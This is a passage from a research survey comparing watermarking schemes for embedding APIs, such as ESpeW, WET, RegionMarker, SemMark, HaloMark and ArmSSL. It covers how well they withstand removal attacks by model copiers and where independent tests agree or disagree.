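| ESpeW | W 4*, E 0, C 4 | Y 1, C 2 | – | Y 4, C 4 | Y 4, E 4, C 4 | E 0 | W 0 of 1* |
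| WET | Y 4, E 4, C 4 | S 4*, Y 4, C 4 | – | Y 0, C 0 | Y 0, E 0, C 0 | E 3 | – |
| RegionMarker | Y 3* | Y 4* | – | Y 3* | Y 3* | – | Y 3 of 3* |
| SemMark | E 4* | – | – | – | E 4* | E 3* | – |
| GeoMark | C 4* | C 4* | – | C 4* | C 4* | – | – |

(The rewording column uses GPT models, and S's entries there rest on the AUC. The table leaves out Yang and colleagues' CSE figures for ESpeW, which repeat Wang and colleagues'. SemMark's result for filtered queries on Enron Spam doesn't count, because Δcos was close to zero.)

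Every entry in the last three rows has an asterisk. The only outside test of a region watermark is by Chen and colleagues, who rebuilt RegionMarker and tried it on innocent models but did not attack it. Designers also choose which attacks to include. SemMark leaves out rewording and shifts, GeoMark leaves out the filtering of test queries, and nobody has run SPA against any of the three.

Results for the older schemes can differ greatly between research groups. For WARDEN under CSE, Yang and colleagues detected the watermark on MIND but not on AG News. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, with p-values above 0.05 on MIND and below 10⁻⁷ on AG News. ESpeW did better, except in the *From Essence to Defense* test at a share of 50%. Chen and colleagues measured p-values below 10⁻⁸ for ESpeW on all four datasets after CSE, the first independent confirmation of Wang and colleagues' result.

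Yang and colleagues point out that real attackers often try several methods and need only one to work. An attacker could also combine methods, for example by rewording the texts, running CSE on the embeddings and then reordering the coordinates. None of the three region papers reports a combined attack.

### Attackers who know more, and newer schemes

All these tests also assume that the copier sees only watermarked embeddings. *HaloMark* considers an attacker who has many matched pairs of clean and watermarked embeddings, and notes that RegionMarker and SemMark don't address this case. As with WET, customers who kept embeddings from before the watermark was added could assemble such pairs.

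*HaloMark* tested a simpler design in which a hash of the embedding chooses the signal, much as a region does. Like *HaloMark*'s version of ESpeW, this design failed once the attacker had trained a network on 100,000 pairs to turn watermarked vectors back into clean ones. The design differs from all three region watermarks, and the experiment involved no clone, but the result shows that an attacker who can see examples of a content-dependent signal can sometimes remove it.

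How well any such watermark resists removal may depend on the embedding model. *HaloMark* tested 11 models and found that its own watermark survived only on those whose embeddings vary along enough different directions. On the others, as few as ten pairs were enough to train a successful attack.

*HaloMark* protects its own vectors with a fresh nonce for each one. A provider can't detect clones just by reusing this method, because a clone trained on squared error averages out random differences between vectors and so wouldn't learn a signal that relied on the nonce.

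Another recent scheme, *ArmSSL* (2026), puts the watermark in the model itself. The owner takes an encoder trained without labels and fine-tunes it on pairs of inputs, one clean and one watermarked. To test a suspect service, the owner compares the cosines between its embeddings of such pairs. The comparison uses only the suspect's own outputs, so rotating the embeddings wouldn't affect it. But this version of the test is for a thief who puts the stolen encoder itself online, not for one who trains a clone on the encoder's outputs.
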